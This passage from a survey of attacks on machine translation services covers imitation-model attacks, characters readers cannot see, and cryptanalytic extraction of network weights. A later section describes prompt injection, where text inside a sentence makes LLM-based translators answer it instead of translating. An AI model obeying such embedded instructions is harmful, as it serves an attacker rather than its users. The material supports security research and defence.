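| Malicious nonsense | Google | 88.0% | 34.3% | 17.5% | 31 |
| Malicious nonsense | Bing | 90.5% | 29.2% | 14.5% | 26 |
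| Malicious nonsense | Systran | 91.0% | 37.4% | 11.0% | 20 |

The team found a flip for 175 of the 200 sentences on the copy of Google's translator, and the paper gives a transfer rate of 22.0% to Google itself. As the paper defines the rate, that means about 38 of the 175 flips also worked on Google. But all six rates are multiples of half a percent, as they would be if the team had divided by 200 instead, and no whole number out of the 154 flips that worked on the Systran copy gives Systran's rate of 23.0%. If the team did divide by 200, the attack succeeded on Google for 44 sentences.

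Most attacks that worked on a copy failed on the service, as often happens with substitutes for image classifiers. But an attacker who needs only one embarrassing mistranslation can keep trying. At a transfer rate of 22.0%, ten flips for unrelated sentences have about a 92% chance of including at least one that works on Google. Causing a mistranslation of one particular sentence is much harder.

A copy that closely matched its service on ordinary sentences didn't necessarily produce better attacks. The copy of Systran had the highest inter-system BLEU, followed by the copies of Bing and then Google. But malicious nonsense transferred most often to Google, then Bing, then Systran. Three services are too few to establish a pattern, and some may be easier to fool than others. Still, the result fits the earlier evidence that copies match their victims less well on unusual inputs.

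The universal attacks took more manual work, so the team measured each on only one service. For the *Siehe* trigger, they compared Systran's translations of the 200 sentences before and after adding the phrase. They set up the BLEU comparison so that an unchanged translation followed by a translation of the added words would still score 100. The score was 5.46, so the new translations had almost nothing in common with the old ones. Adding two different sets of seven random word pieces instead gave scores of 62.2 and 58.8. Random additions therefore also disturbed Systran's translations, but the phrase found by the search did far more damage.

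To test the suffix dropper on Bing, Wallace and colleagues placed the phrase between ten beginnings, such as "Earth is the third planet from the Sun", and ten endings written to look like secret messages. In 76 of the 100 combinations, Bing either left out both the phrase and the ending or replaced them with punctuation. Each beginning and ending appeared in ten combinations, so this is a narrower test than one with 100 unrelated texts. The paper reports no comparison with a random phrase, but a commercial translator probably wouldn't regularly drop the end of a text after just any few odd words.

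### What the copy added

An attacker might not need a copy of Google's translator, since attacks made on any good English-to-German translator might also transfer to Google's. To check this, Wallace and colleagues trained a control model, a Transformer of the same size as the copy, on the human translations in WMT14. The copy had been trained on the same English sentences, but with Google's translations. Attacks made on the control model transferred to Google's translator 8.8% of the time.

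The paper describes this as "about half as often" as with the copy but does not identify the attack. The comparison was probably with malicious nonsense, because this rate is almost exactly half of the 17.5% for malicious nonsense on Google but only 40% of the 22.0% for targeted flips. If the control test used a similar number of sentences, about 15 attacks succeeded, compared with 31 for the copy. Chance alone is unlikely to explain that difference, but the numbers are too small to show that the copy exactly doubles the success rate.

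So an attacker could get roughly half the benefit without sending Google any training queries. Whether the other half is worth the cost depends mainly on whether the attacker pays for the translations or scrapes them from a free page. The team ran this control only on Google, so it doesn't show how much the copies helped against Bing and Systran.

### Misleading the attacker's training

A provider could try to make its answers less useful for training a copy. *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) had proposed a defence for image classifiers that returns altered probabilities, which remain useful to a customer but mislead the training of a copy. The paper also reported that hiding the probabilities often gave little protection. Against Knockoff Nets, returning only labels reduced the copy's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, though by 23.4 points on images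 of 200 bird species.

Training changes a copy's weights in small steps, each in a direction that reduces its error on the victim's answer. For a classifier with *K* classes, this direction is a weighted sum:

direction = y₁g₁ + y₂g₂ + … + y_K g_K

Here *y₁* is the probability the victim reports for the first class, and *g₁* is the direction that would most increase the logarithm of the copy's probability for that class. The provider changes the direction of the training step by changing the reported probabilities.

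The provider can't see the attacker's copy, so it estimates the *g* values on a stand-in network. Orekondy and colleagues got their best results from a stand-in with random, untrained weights. For each class, the provider considers an answer that gives that class a probability of 100%, then selects the answer whose training direction is furthest from the true direction. It mixes this answer with the true probabilities, up to a fixed limit on the total change.

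Suppose a classifier gives a photograph probabilities of 66% for "cat", 24% for "dog" and 10% for "fox". The stand-in has only two weights, and its directions for the three classes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). The unaltered probabilities give a training direction of (0.56, 0.14), and the direction for "fox" points furthest away from it. If the provider may change the probabilities by up to 0.5 in total, it returns 48% for "cat", 17% for "dog" and 35% for "fox". The customer still sees "cat" as most likely, but the training direction turns by 68 degrees, to about (0.13, −0.18). With a limit of 0.9, the top answer would change to "fox", and an honest customer would get the wrong label.

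In a real network, the turn was usually smaller. On CIFAR-10, Orekondy and colleagues measured an average of 24.9 degrees at a setting that kept the victim's accuracy within 10% of normal. For this measurement, they gave the defence the copy's exact weights, which a provider wouldn't have. The cosine of 24.9 degrees is 0.91, so a small training step of the same length would still make about 91% of the intended progress. But an attacker takes thousands of such steps, and the errors can add up.

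With 50,000 queries, Knockoff Nets normally produced a copy that recognised handwritten digits with 99.1% accuracy. The defence reduced this to 69.8% and lowered the victim's accuracy by less than one percentage point. On the bird species, the copy's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9%, and the victim's fell by two points. Random noise that reduced the copies' accuracy as much lowered the victim's far more than the defence did.

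Orekondy and colleagues also tested attackers who changed their methods to get around the defence. Some used another network design or training algorithm, and others sent each picture several times. The most effective change was to ignore the probabilities and train on the top label alone. Even then, the defence reduced the copy's accuracy by 9 percentage points, presumably because it had changed some of the top labels. A version of the defence that always kept the correct top label gave almost no protection against this method. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) later reported a label-only copying attack that evaded prediction poisoning better than the attacks it was compared with in tests on CIFAR-10.

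### Poisoning translations

The classifier method needs a separate gradient for each possible answer. This is manageable for ten or 200 classes, but a translator chooses from about 5,000 to 50,000 word pieces at every position. Wallace and colleagues replaced the calculation with a search over complete translations:

1. Translate the customer's sentence as usual. Using ten stand-in models, compute the gradient that an attacker would get by training on this translation. The stand-ins are versions of one Transformer saved at different points in its training, since the provider knows neither the copy's weights nor how far its training has progressed.
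2. Generate 100 other translations of the same sentence, 20 from each of five methods. Some of these methods look for the most probable wording, and others choose words partly at random.
3. Compute each candidate's BLEU score against the original translation, and discard those below a threshold of 70, 80 or 90.
4. Compute the gradient for each remaining candidate and select the one at the greatest angle from the original's gradient.
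5. Return the selected candidate if its angle is larger than the average measured on a separate set of sentences. Otherwise, or if no candidate passed the threshold, return the original translation.

One German test sentence means "other places around the country had similar rooms". The victim's alternatives included "other sites in the country had similar rooms", which is fine, and "another place in the country had similar rooms", which changes a plural to a singular. The BLEU threshold doesn't reliably remove serious changes. The earlier example with the wrong day scored 70.7 and would have passed a threshold of 70. The defence can give honest customers errors that the original translation didn't contain.

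Wallace and colleagues tested the defence on their own German-to-English model, trained on TED talks. The attacker used the same architecture and training sentences as the victim. In one setting, the defence lowered the victim's BLEU score from 34.6 to 33.8 and the copy's from 34.5 to 32.7. The victim lost 0.8 points, but its lead over the copy grew from 0.1 to 1.1. A provider could also weaken copies by selling a worse translator, but that would lower both scores equally.

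The defence also made the copy less useful for attacking the victim. The team used each copy to turn 400 sentences into malicious nonsense, then tested the results on the victim.

| Lowest BLEU score allowed | Sentences given the original translation | Inter-system BLEU | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | All | 69.7 | 38% |
| 90 | 72.84% | 63.9 | 32.5% |
| 80 | 62.3% | 57.8 | 29.5% |
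| 70 | 71.1% | 53.5 | 27.0% |

With the defence on, the victim still returned its original translation for most sentences. At the two looser thresholds, changing the other translations lowered inter-system BLEU well below 62.1, the score between two independently trained models.

A defence of this kind can't reduce the transfer rate to zero, because separately trained models share some weaknesses. To estimate the minimum, Wallace and colleagues trained two Transformers on different halves of the TED data. They found that 11.5% of attacks on one worked on the other, which they call a very rough baseline. By that estimate, the copy had added 26.5 percentage points to the transfer rate. The strictest defence, with a threshold of 70, removed 11 of those points, or about 42%, but the rate was still more than twice the baseline. The other two settings removed 21% and 32% of the added points.

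Wallace and colleagues didn't test the defence against an attacker who knows about it, whereas Orekondy and colleagues had tried several such attackers. The best response to the classifier defence was to ignore the probabilities, but that would make no difference here because a translation service doesn't return any. An attacker could still change other parts of the training or collect more translations, and the paper doesn't show how much of the copy's lost quality this would restore. The transfer rate without the defence was 38%, more than twice the rates for malicious nonsense on the live services, so the defence's benefit for Google or Bing might be different.

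The defence would also be expensive to run. For each sentence, the provider generates 100 extra translations and, if they all pass the threshold, computes a gradient for each on ten models. The provider can do this work in parallel but still has to pay for the computers. Later researchers developed other ways to alter a model's answers. According to *Model-Guardian* (2025), the existing defences of this type still affected honest customers, and they weakened copies but did not stop attackers from making them.

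Providers have simpler options for some of the attacks. Wallace and colleagues suggest that a language model could recognise malicious nonsense because the English is ungrammatical. Seven copies of *Siehe* at the end of an English sentence should be just as easy to spot, although a strict filter would also reject badly typed messages from honest users. The flip from 102°F to 22°C is harder to filter because the English sentence is ordinary. A service could check whether the translation preserves numbers and units, but it would need other checks for a word such as "happy".

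### Disclosure and the public record

Wallace and colleagues reported the vulnerabilities to the three companies and gave them the proposed defence. They chose somewhat ludicrous examples to avoid revealing mistakes that could harm real users. The attacks worked in April 2020. Wallace and colleagues posted the first version of the paper on 30 April, and a conference published it in November. The paper doesn't record what the companies changed in response, so its success rates describe the services as they were that spring.

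The case later became a standard reference for security teams. MITRE, a non-profit US research organisation, included it in the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, an early catalogue of attacks on machine learning. Its successor, *ATLAS*, describes attackers' goals and techniques and illustrates them with case studies. MITRE (2021) launched the ATLAS website in June of that year with 13 cases.

The ATLAS record, as reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Attack on Machine Translation Services*, lists nine steps, from gathering information to damaging the services' reputation. It names Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research as the actor and classifies the case as an exercise because researchers carried out the attack to demonstrate a weakness. One sentence in a shorter entry from the public vulnerability database AVID, *Attack on Machine Translation Service* (2023), attributes the mistranslations, including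 the dropped sentences, to Google and Systran but omits Bing. Wallace and colleagues found all three services susceptible to the different attacks, and their count of 76 dropped endings out of 100 comes from Bing.

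## Attacks on translation services since 2021

The copies that Wallace and colleagues made in 2020 scored within one BLEU point of the original services, but none scored higher. A copy can outperform the original if the attacker cares about only one kind of text. In *Student Surpasses Teacher*, Xu, He and colleagues (2021) used translations from Google and Bing to train copies that translated legal documents better than those services did.

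### Copies that beat the services they learned from

The attacker in this study has many sentences from one field but no translations of them, so it sends them to one or more translation services and trains a model on the results. If two services translate the same sentence, the training data contains it twice, once with each translation.

Xu and colleagues used two collections of German sentences, with two million from legal texts and 579,000 from the Koran. They then compared the services and the copies on 1,000 other sentences from each collection, using human English translations as the reference.

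| Text | Service copied | Service's BLEU | Copy's BLEU | Estimated cost of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Google | 30.43 | 31.99 | $6,822 |
| Law | Bing | 34.22 | 35.45 | $3,396 |
| Law | Both | | 34.94 | $10,218 |
| Koran | Google | 14.31 | 14.63 | $1,211 |
| Koran | Bing | 13.24 | 13.71 | $590 |
| Koran | Both | | 15.25 | $1,801 |

Each copy of a single service outscored that service by 0.32 to 1.56 points. Repeating the training five times changed the scores little, with standard deviations of at most 0.11. The smallest gains are still doubtful, because a different set of 1,000 test sentences might have given a different result.

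Combining the services helped on the Koran, where a copy trained on translations from both Google and Bing beat Google, the better of the two, by 0.94 points. On legal text, the combined copy did worse than the copy of Bing alone. Google scored almost four points below Bing on legal text, so half of the combined copy's training data came from a weaker translator.

A copy can be more accurate than the model it was trained on if that model's mistakes are erratic. Suppose a service usually translates a legal term correctly but sometimes uses one of several wrong words. A copy trained on thousands of examples will mostly learn the correct word. An experiment with film reviews fits this explanation. Xu and colleagues added random noise to the scores of a classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative, which cut its accuracy from 87.92% to 78.06%. The copy's accuracy fell by only a quarter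 as much, from 90.44% to 87.98%. Random noise had already proved a poor defence for image classifiers.

Xu and colleagues also cite a theorem from research on domain adaptation, the problem of making a model work on a new kind of text. The theorem limits the copy's error to at most the sum of the victim's error on its own kind of text, twice the distance between the two kinds of text, and a term for the disagreement between copy and victim. The victim's limit is the same but without the disagreement term, so the copy's limit can never be lower than the victim's, and the theorem can't explain why the copy does better.

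The copies may have outperformed Google and Bing partly because Xu and colleagues built them on mBART, a public network already trained on text in many languages. In a separate test, they trained their own victims and used copies that were not built on mBART. These copies still outscored their victims by 0.49 and 1.15 points on legal text. On the Koran, one outscored its victim by 0.22 points and the other scored slightly lower than its victim, 10.30 against 10.33.

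The largest gains came from classifying the sentiment of financial statements. Google's service was right 68.35% of the time and IBM's 58.73%, while a copy trained on both services' answers reached 89.82%. The 1,968 queries fell within the free allowance. There was a lot of room for improvement because general services were poor at this specialised task.

These results concern only the attacker's chosen field, and Xu and colleagues note that copies had not beaten their victims on the victims' own kind of text. A model trained on human translations of the legal sentences scored 38.52, higher than any of the copies. But Xu and colleagues estimate that commissioning those translations would cost $1.6 million, more than 150 times the price of querying both services.

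### Changing characters that readers can't see

Wallace and colleagues had to use their copies to search for inputs that cause mistranslations. In *Bad Characters* (2021), Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues found changes to the input that alter the output often enough for an attacker to search directly on the live service, using only its translations.

Computers store each character as a number. Unicode, the standard list of these numbers, covers more than 140,000 characters, including some that look identical and some that print nothing at all. A reader sees the shapes on the screen, but a translation model receives the numbers. Boucher and colleagues used this difference in four ways:

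- Invisible characters can break a word into pieces that the model doesn't recognise.
- Look-alike characters, or homoglyphs, replace ordinary letters. When the team typed "paypal" into Google Translate with the Cyrillic letter а in place of the Latin a, the Russian output was *папа*, meaning "father".
- Control characters, which exist so that Arabic or Hebrew can appear within English text, can reverse the order in which characters are displayed. In one example, the reader sees "Send money to account 1234", but the stored number is 4321, and the French translation says 4321.
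- A backspace can hide an extra character from the reader while leaving it in the stored text. This is harder to use in practice because copying text from a screen usually loses the hidden character.

Boucher and colleagues chose the positions of the changes with differential evolution, a search method that needs no gradients:

1. Create 32 random sets of changes and have the service translate the sentence with each set.
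2. Score each set by the number of single-character edits that separate the new translation from the original one.
3. Make new candidates by taking the difference between two existing sets and adding it to a third. Keep a new candidate if it scores at least as well as the one it would replace.
4. Repeat for up to ten rounds.

This comes to about 350 queries per sentence, at one translation per candidate. The team ran the search on 500 sentences with a public English-to-French model from Facebook, allowing up to five changes per sentence. All four kinds of change lowered the model's BLEU score, and more changes lowered it further. The team also tested classifiers. Across all the language models tested, one change could do significant damage, and three made most of the models practically useless.

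The cost of queries limited the test on Google's and Microsoft's live translators to 20 short sentences and three rounds of search. The attacks worked on both services, and sentences altered to fool one also lowered the other's scores. An attacker could therefore search on one service and send only the finished text to another. The sample is too small to estimate how often this would succeed.

Two months earlier, *Fall of Giants* (2021) had described part of this attack. It identified 24 characters that an attacker could use to invisibly disrupt text models. According to *Invisible Threats* (2023), the earlier attack also made Google Translate produce wrong results.

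Providers can defend against most of these changes without retraining the model. Boucher and colleagues converted each altered sentence into an image and used text-recognition software to read it back. This stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used look-alikes. It also lowered the translator's BLEU score on unaltered text by 6.2%, because the software sometimes misread it. Removing invisible characters and putting the stored text in the order that the reader sees takes less computation. Look-alikes are harder to remove, because the provider needs a list of characters that resemble each other, and some of them are ordinary letters in other languages.

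### Searching for gibberish that translates

Chertkov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2023), in *Translate your gibberish*, also searched live services directly, but for a different kind of failure, in which Google, DeepL or Yandex translates a meaningless string of seven Russian letters into real English words. Russian has 33 letters, so there are about 43 billion (33⁷) possible strings. The team limited itself to 1,000 queries per service.

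The search used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to measure the perplexity of each Russian string and its translation. Perplexity is low for ordinary writing and high for nonsense. The score to be minimised was the translation's perplexity minus the Russian string's, plus a penalty for translations that were very short or contained symbols. The search kept a probability for each possible combination of letters, drew 50 strings at a time, and shifted the probabilities towards the best five.

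The search found "ъувщжёь", which Google translated as "Knight", and "здблоьп", which Yandex translated as "hello". In the published lists of the 33 best strings for each service, 30 of Google's translations are real words or names, compared with 16 of Yandex's and 13 of DeepL's. Most of the other translations spell out the Russian letters in the Latin alphabet, which is a sensible way to handle a meaningless string.

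Some of the supposed failures are also sensible. DeepL translated "быншийя" as "former", which is *бывший* in Russian. A service that corrects typing errors would make the same guess, and most customers would want it to. Eleven of Google's 33 translations are "Kommersant", the name of a Russian newspaper. All eleven strings begin with ъ, the newspaper's emblem, so Google's model had probably learned a real association.

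The search may also contribute less than the examples suggest. DeepL returned "Feelings" for one of the first 50 strings, which were drawn before the search had any results to guide it. Chertkov and colleagues don't report how many real words 1,000 random strings would have produced.

The researchers found a clearer error by joining 49 of the strings into one long input. DeepL translated such inputs into English phrases but failed to translate those phrases back into Russian. In one case it returned nothing, and in another it returned Russian that meant "representative professional educational institution". The researchers found this failure only on DeepL.

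Wallace and colleagues' malicious nonsense was more dangerous than Chertkov and colleagues' attack because Wallace's group chose the German message in advance. Chertkov and colleagues' search rewards any fluent English, so the attacker can't control what the English says.

### When a changed translation is an error

The typing errors show a general difficulty in measuring these attacks. If an attacker changes "Monday" to "Tuesday" in an English sentence, a correct translation also changes, so its BLEU score against the old reference falls. Invisible characters largely avoid this problem, because the sentence looks the same to a reader and should have the same translation. Attacks that replace words need a measure that accounts for the change in the input.

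Merkhofer, Henderson and colleagues, in *Practical Attacks on Machine Translation Using Paraphrase*, adopted such a measure in 2022. They count an attack as successful only if it damages the translation more than it changes the original sentence:

S = 1 + (relative fall in translation quality) − (change in the source sentence)

An attack succeeds if S is greater than 1, which means the translation loses a larger fraction of its quality than the source sentence changes. Both are measured with chrF, which resembles BLEU but compares short runs of characters instead of words. Suppose the altered English sentence has a similarity of 0.93 to the original, a change of 0.07. If the translation's score falls from 60 to 54, it has lost a tenth of its quality, and S is 1 + 0.10 − 0.07 = 1.03. If the score falls only to 57, S is 0.98 and the attack fails, even though the translation got worse.

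The chrF scores in the two languages also can't be compared directly, because they are on different scales. In an example from Merkhofer and colleagues, a headline and a longer sentence about security for an Afghan election have a chrF score of 0.61 in English, 0.65 in German and 0.58 in Czech, but only 0.13 in Chinese. The team therefore rescaled the scores using results for matching samples of text in all four languages. Without this correction, some attacks appeared to succeed only because the scales differed.

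The measure still compares spelling rather than meaning. In one successful attack, "announced Thursday" became "announced Today (thursday)", which was translated into German as "Today (Saturday)". "Saturday" is a real error, but "today" is a correct translation of what the attacker added, and the score penalises both. In another, the altered sentence read "Prince Harry detonated most recently detected mine in Angola", and the German translation meant that Prince Harry had last detonated in Angola. The altered English was ungrammatical, so some of the damage can be attributed to the input rather than the translator.

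### Attacking a translator without querying it

Merkhofer and colleagues used this stricter test to measure how much an attacker gains from querying the target. They attacked eight public translation models: four from English to German, two to Czech and two to Chinese. Their program used 2.3 million known paraphrases to produce up to 1,000 rewordings of each of 1,418 news sentences. It translated the rewordings and chose the one that changed the translation most while changing the English least.

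For the results in the table, the team chose the rewordings by testing them on either the target or other models, without a human translation for comparison.

| Models used to choose the rewording | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| The target | 8 of 8 |
| One other model | 2 of 56 |
| The seven other models together | 4 of 8 |
| All eight models, including the target | 7 of 8 |

Each attack in the table is a full set of 1,418 sentences, and it succeeds if S is above 1 for the whole set. Querying the target makes a large difference to success compared with using one other model, and a smaller difference compared with using seven. S was modestly higher for attacks chosen on the target (1.04 to 1.20) than for those chosen on the other seven models (0.97 to 1.02). For most models, querying the target added six to nine percentage points of damage.

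The gap was narrower for individual sentences. S was still above 1 for 35% of them when one other model supplied the rewordings, compared with 66% when the target did. Some of those successes are probably luck, because any rewording can happen to lower a score slightly.

Queries also help little without good candidates. Merkhofer and colleagues tested an earlier attack, Seq2Sick, which replaces words with others that the model represents with similar numbers. It averaged 313 queries per sentence on the target but passed the test on only one of the eight models, because its replacements changed the meaning of the English too much.

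The team couldn't predict which attacks would transfer. Three of the eight translators were the same mBART network set to different output languages, but attacks made on one of them worked no better on the other two than on the rest. When the attacker could measure damage against a human translation, the number of successful transfers from a single model rose from 2 to 16 out of 56. A real attacker would rarely have a human translation of every sentence.

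None of the models in this study had been trained to imitate the target. Attacks developed on Wallace and colleagues' copy of Google's translator transferred to it about twice as often as attacks developed on a model trained without Google's answers. A copy is therefore probably more useful to an attacker than one unrelated model, but less useful than the target itself. The two studies define success differently, and Merkhofer and colleagues didn't attack live services, so the studies' figures can't be combined.

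### Text that the model obeys instead of translating

Translators built on large language models have a weakness that an attacker can exploit without any search. Such a translator adds an instruction, such as "Translate this into German", to the customer's text and gives both to a general language model. If the text contains its own instruction, the model may follow that one instead. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

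In *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024) tested whether models would answer a question instead of translating it when a sentence placed before the question told them to. They used 817 general-knowledge questions and models from the GPT-3, Llama 2 and T5 families. Every correct translation should end in a question mark, so they counted the outputs that did. For translation from English to German, the average share of outputs ending in a question mark fell from 73.1% without the added sentence to 48.6% with it.

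BLEU would have missed many of these failures. For example, one source text was a question about which movies are still banned in Australia for being offensive. A good translation that used the words "films" and "offensiveness" scored 23, while an output that answered the question with "No movies are banned in Australia for being offensive" scored 39 because it shared more word sequences with the reference translation.

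Larger models were sometimes easier to mislead. When the GPT-3 models translated from English to German or French, the medium-sized ones were the hardest to mislead and the largest did much worse. Two later versions of the largest model reversed this trend, perhaps because OpenAI had trained them on computer code or trained them more to follow instructions. Including one example of a correct translation in the prompt also removed the trend in Llama 2.

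In *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024) extended the test to the systems in that year's WMT translation competition, including four commercial online services. They also tried a second format, in which the attacker's text contains an English sentence, its finished translation and then a new request to answer a question. The model may then answer the question as if the translation task were over. The table gives the share of outputs that another language model, GPT-4o mini, judged to be answers.

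| Kind of system | No attack | "Don't translate" | Finished translation, then a new request |
|---|---|---|---|
| General language models | 6% | 46% | 39% |
| Language models fine-tuned for translation | 6% | 26% | 31% |
| Commercial online services | 7% | 14% | 32% |
| Other translation systems | 6% | 22% | 30% |

The answers counted in the first column are probably mostly the judge's mistakes, since those questions contained no instruction to answer. Allowing for those mistakes, the plain request worked on about 40% of attempts against general models and 7% against online services. The second format worked much more often against online services, at about 25%. When the researchers wrapped the same trick in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, the share of answers from online services fell to 6%, no higher than without an attack.

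Fine-tuning a language model for translation seems to help, at least against the plain request, but the model still receives the customer's text and the provider's instruction as one piece of text. The competition kept the online services anonymous, so the results can't be attributed to Google or any other company. They also don't show whether those services used language models.

The test questions were harmless, but an attacker could use the same weakness in a post that a website translates automatically. Unlike the flips that Wallace and colleagues found, this attack takes one query, and someone with no technical knowledge could try it.

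Researchers have also attacked speech translation. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes small changes to a recording that make Seamless, Meta's speech translator, produce a meaning chosen by the attacker. Larger changes tended to work better but were easier to hear.

### Whether the older attacks still work

Providers update their translators without announcing which weaknesses they have fixed. During their study, Chertkov and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce their Google results in current browsers, because those results came from an old version of the translator that loaded only in an older browser. The DeepL and Yandex results still held when they published the study in March 2023.

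*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that invisible and look-alike characters both still deceive models that detect spam text messages. The altered messages also survived transmission between real phones and looked normal on Android and iOS. The program garak, which checks language models for known weaknesses, now includes a test based on Boucher and colleagues' four kinds of change. Neither source tests Google's or Microsoft's translator, and either company could easily have started removing invisible characters since 2021. Prompt injection is harder to filter out, because the instruction consists of ordinary words that a customer might want translated. The rates that Miceli-Barone and Sun measured, though, are for the models of 2024, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, and may be very different for their successors.

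## Recovering a network's exact weights, 2020 to 2026

A copy trained on a service's translations need not have weights that resemble those of the service's model. Some researchers have instead tried to calculate a model's weights from its outputs, as Tramèr and colleagues did for logistic regression. If the calculation works, the copy agrees with the original on practically every input, including the unusual ones on which imitation models tend to differ.

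Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treated recovering a network's weights as a problem in cryptanalysis, the study of breaking codes. A block cipher, a common kind of encryption, scrambles a message in rounds using a secret key, much as a neural network transforms its input in layers using secret weights. Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that protect the key from someone who can encrypt any message they like. Developers design neural networks to be accurate, not to resist such attacks, so Carlini and colleagues would have been very surprised if the networks had resisted them.

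### Finding where the slope changes

The attack works on networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a bias, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. As the input moves along a straight line, the network's output changes at a constant rate until some neuron switches on or off, and then the rate jumps. A critical point is an input at which a neuron switches.

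Consider a network with two inputs and one hidden neuron:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3 · max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 4) + 1

The attacker knows the form of the network but none of its five numbers, and sends these queries:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 |
| (3, 0) | 7 |
| (4, 0) | 13 |
| (2, 1) | 1 |
| (2, −1) | 4 |

The first four queries change only x₁. The output is flat between x₁ = 0 and 1 and rises by 6 per unit between 3 and 4. If the attacker extends both lines, they meet at x₁ = 2, so (2, 0) should be a critical point. One more query confirms that the output there is 1, the value at which the lines meet. A different value would mean that more than one neuron switches in between, and the attacker would have to search a shorter stretch.

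The last two queries in the table start from the critical point and change x₂. Raising x₂ leaves the output at 1, and lowering it by one unit adds 3. When the neuron is on, the output therefore rises by 6 for each unit of x₁ and falls by 3 for each unit of x₂, so the neuron's weights are in the ratio 1 to −0.5. If the weights are 1 and −0.5, the bias must be −2, because the neuron's total is zero at (2, 0).

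The true weights and bias are 2, −1 and −4, exactly twice the recovered values of 1, −0.5 and −2. The attacker can't discover this factor of two but doesn't need it. Halving a neuron's input weights and bias and doubling its output weight leaves the network's output unchanged, so 6 · max(0, x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 2) + 1 matches the original for every input.

The sign of the factor does matter. Here the sign is obvious because the output is flat on the side where the neuron is off. In a larger network, the other neurons keep the output changing on both sides, so the change in slope alone doesn't determine the sign. If the slope goes from 5 to 11, the neuron may have switched on and started adding 6, or switched off and stopped subtracting 6.

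### Removing one layer at a time

In a deeper network, a search along random lines finds critical points from all the layers. Carlini and colleagues calculate the weight ratios at each point as if it belonged to the first layer. Two points from the same first-layer neuron give the same ratios, while points from deeper layers give ratios that match nothing else, so the attacker keeps only the ratios that repeat. Once the attacker has recovered the whole first layer, including the signs, they can compute its output for any input without querying the victim, which leaves a network with one fewer layer to recover.

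The second layer is harder to recover because the attacker controls its inputs only indirectly. At any point, about half of the first layer's neurons are off, and the attacker learns nothing about the second-layer weights attached to them. Carlini and colleagues collect several critical points for the same neuron, recover some of its weights from each, and join the partial lists where they overlap.

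Errors also grow from layer to layer. The first measurements are accurate to about one part in a million, but by the second layer the error is about one part in 10,000, which can make the third layer impossible to recover. To correct this, the attacker uses the partial copy to predict more of a neuron's critical points, searches for the real ones nearby, and solves for the weights again. This reduced the relative error in a layer from about 3 parts in 100,000 to 3 parts in 100 billion.

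| Inputs, neurons in each hidden layer, outputs | Weights | Queries | Largest error in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784, 32, 1 | 25,120 | 602,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 784, 128, 1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10, 10, 10, 1 | 210 | 66,000 | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 80, 40, 20, 1 | 4,020 | 371,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 40, 20, 10, 10, 1 | 1,110 | 228,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |

The network with 100,480 weights had been trained on handwritten digits, and the attack on it took less than an hour. An earlier method by Jagielski and colleagues needed only 1.2 million queries for a network of the same size, but its largest error in a weight was 0.29, compared with about a billionth for the new method.

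These networks are small. Carlini and colleagues also assume conditions that favor the attacker, who knows the architecture, can send any numbers as input, and receives the complete output of a network that calculates in 64-bit arithmetic (about 16 significant digits). They say that adding noise or returning only labels would easily break the attack.

The other obstacle was finding each neuron's sign. If each layer is sufficiently narrower than the one before, the attacker can find one input that raises a single neuron's total slightly above zero and another that lowers it slightly below. Only the first changes the output, which reveals the sign. This method fails if a hidden layer is wider than the input, as in most useful networks, so Carlini and colleagues had to try every combination of signs in a layer. The number of combinations rises from about a million for 20 neurons to about 10⁷⁷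 for 256.

### Recovering the signs in polynomial time

Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, found a way to test each neuron separately. Starting at a critical point, the attacker makes a tiny change to the input that moves one neuron's total much more than the others', then makes the opposite change from the same point. The neuron passes on the change that makes its total positive and blocks the other, so the output usually changes more when the total becomes positive. The other neurons can obscure this difference at any single point, so the team combined the results from 200 points per neuron.

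With this method, the work grows polynomially, as a fixed power of the number of neurons, instead of doubling with each neuron added. The team used it on a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million weights, and found all 2,048 signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer.

That experiment tested only the recovery of signs, and the team relied on the 2020 method for the rest of the attack. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) describes a later study in which Foerster and colleagues ran both stages together. Their networks had no more than 100 neurons in two hidden layers. Recovering the weights took most of the running time, so a fast method for recovering the signs doesn't make the whole attack fast.

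### Following the bends in the decision boundary

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) showed that exact extraction from hard labels was possible, but only for networks with two classes and at most four hidden neurons, and the attack took exponential time. Researchers had regarded hard labels as a defence because an attacker can't measure a slope without scores.

Carlini and colleagues extracted much larger networks by studying the shape of the decision boundary. The boundary between two classes, such as "dog" and "car", bends only where a neuron switches. The attacker starts anywhere on the boundary and follows it, using the labels to stay on it, until it bends. The bend is a critical point, and the directions of the boundary on either side of it contain information about the neuron's weights. Carlini and colleagues report extracting all 935,370 parameters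 of a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 neurons in four hidden layers.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, dispute the claim about running time. Some neurons are on for nearly every input, so they almost never produce a bend, and an attack that has to find those bends may no longer finish in polynomial time. In their experiments, Canales-Martínez and colleagues had found always-on neurons only in untrained networks, so the problem may be rare in practice.

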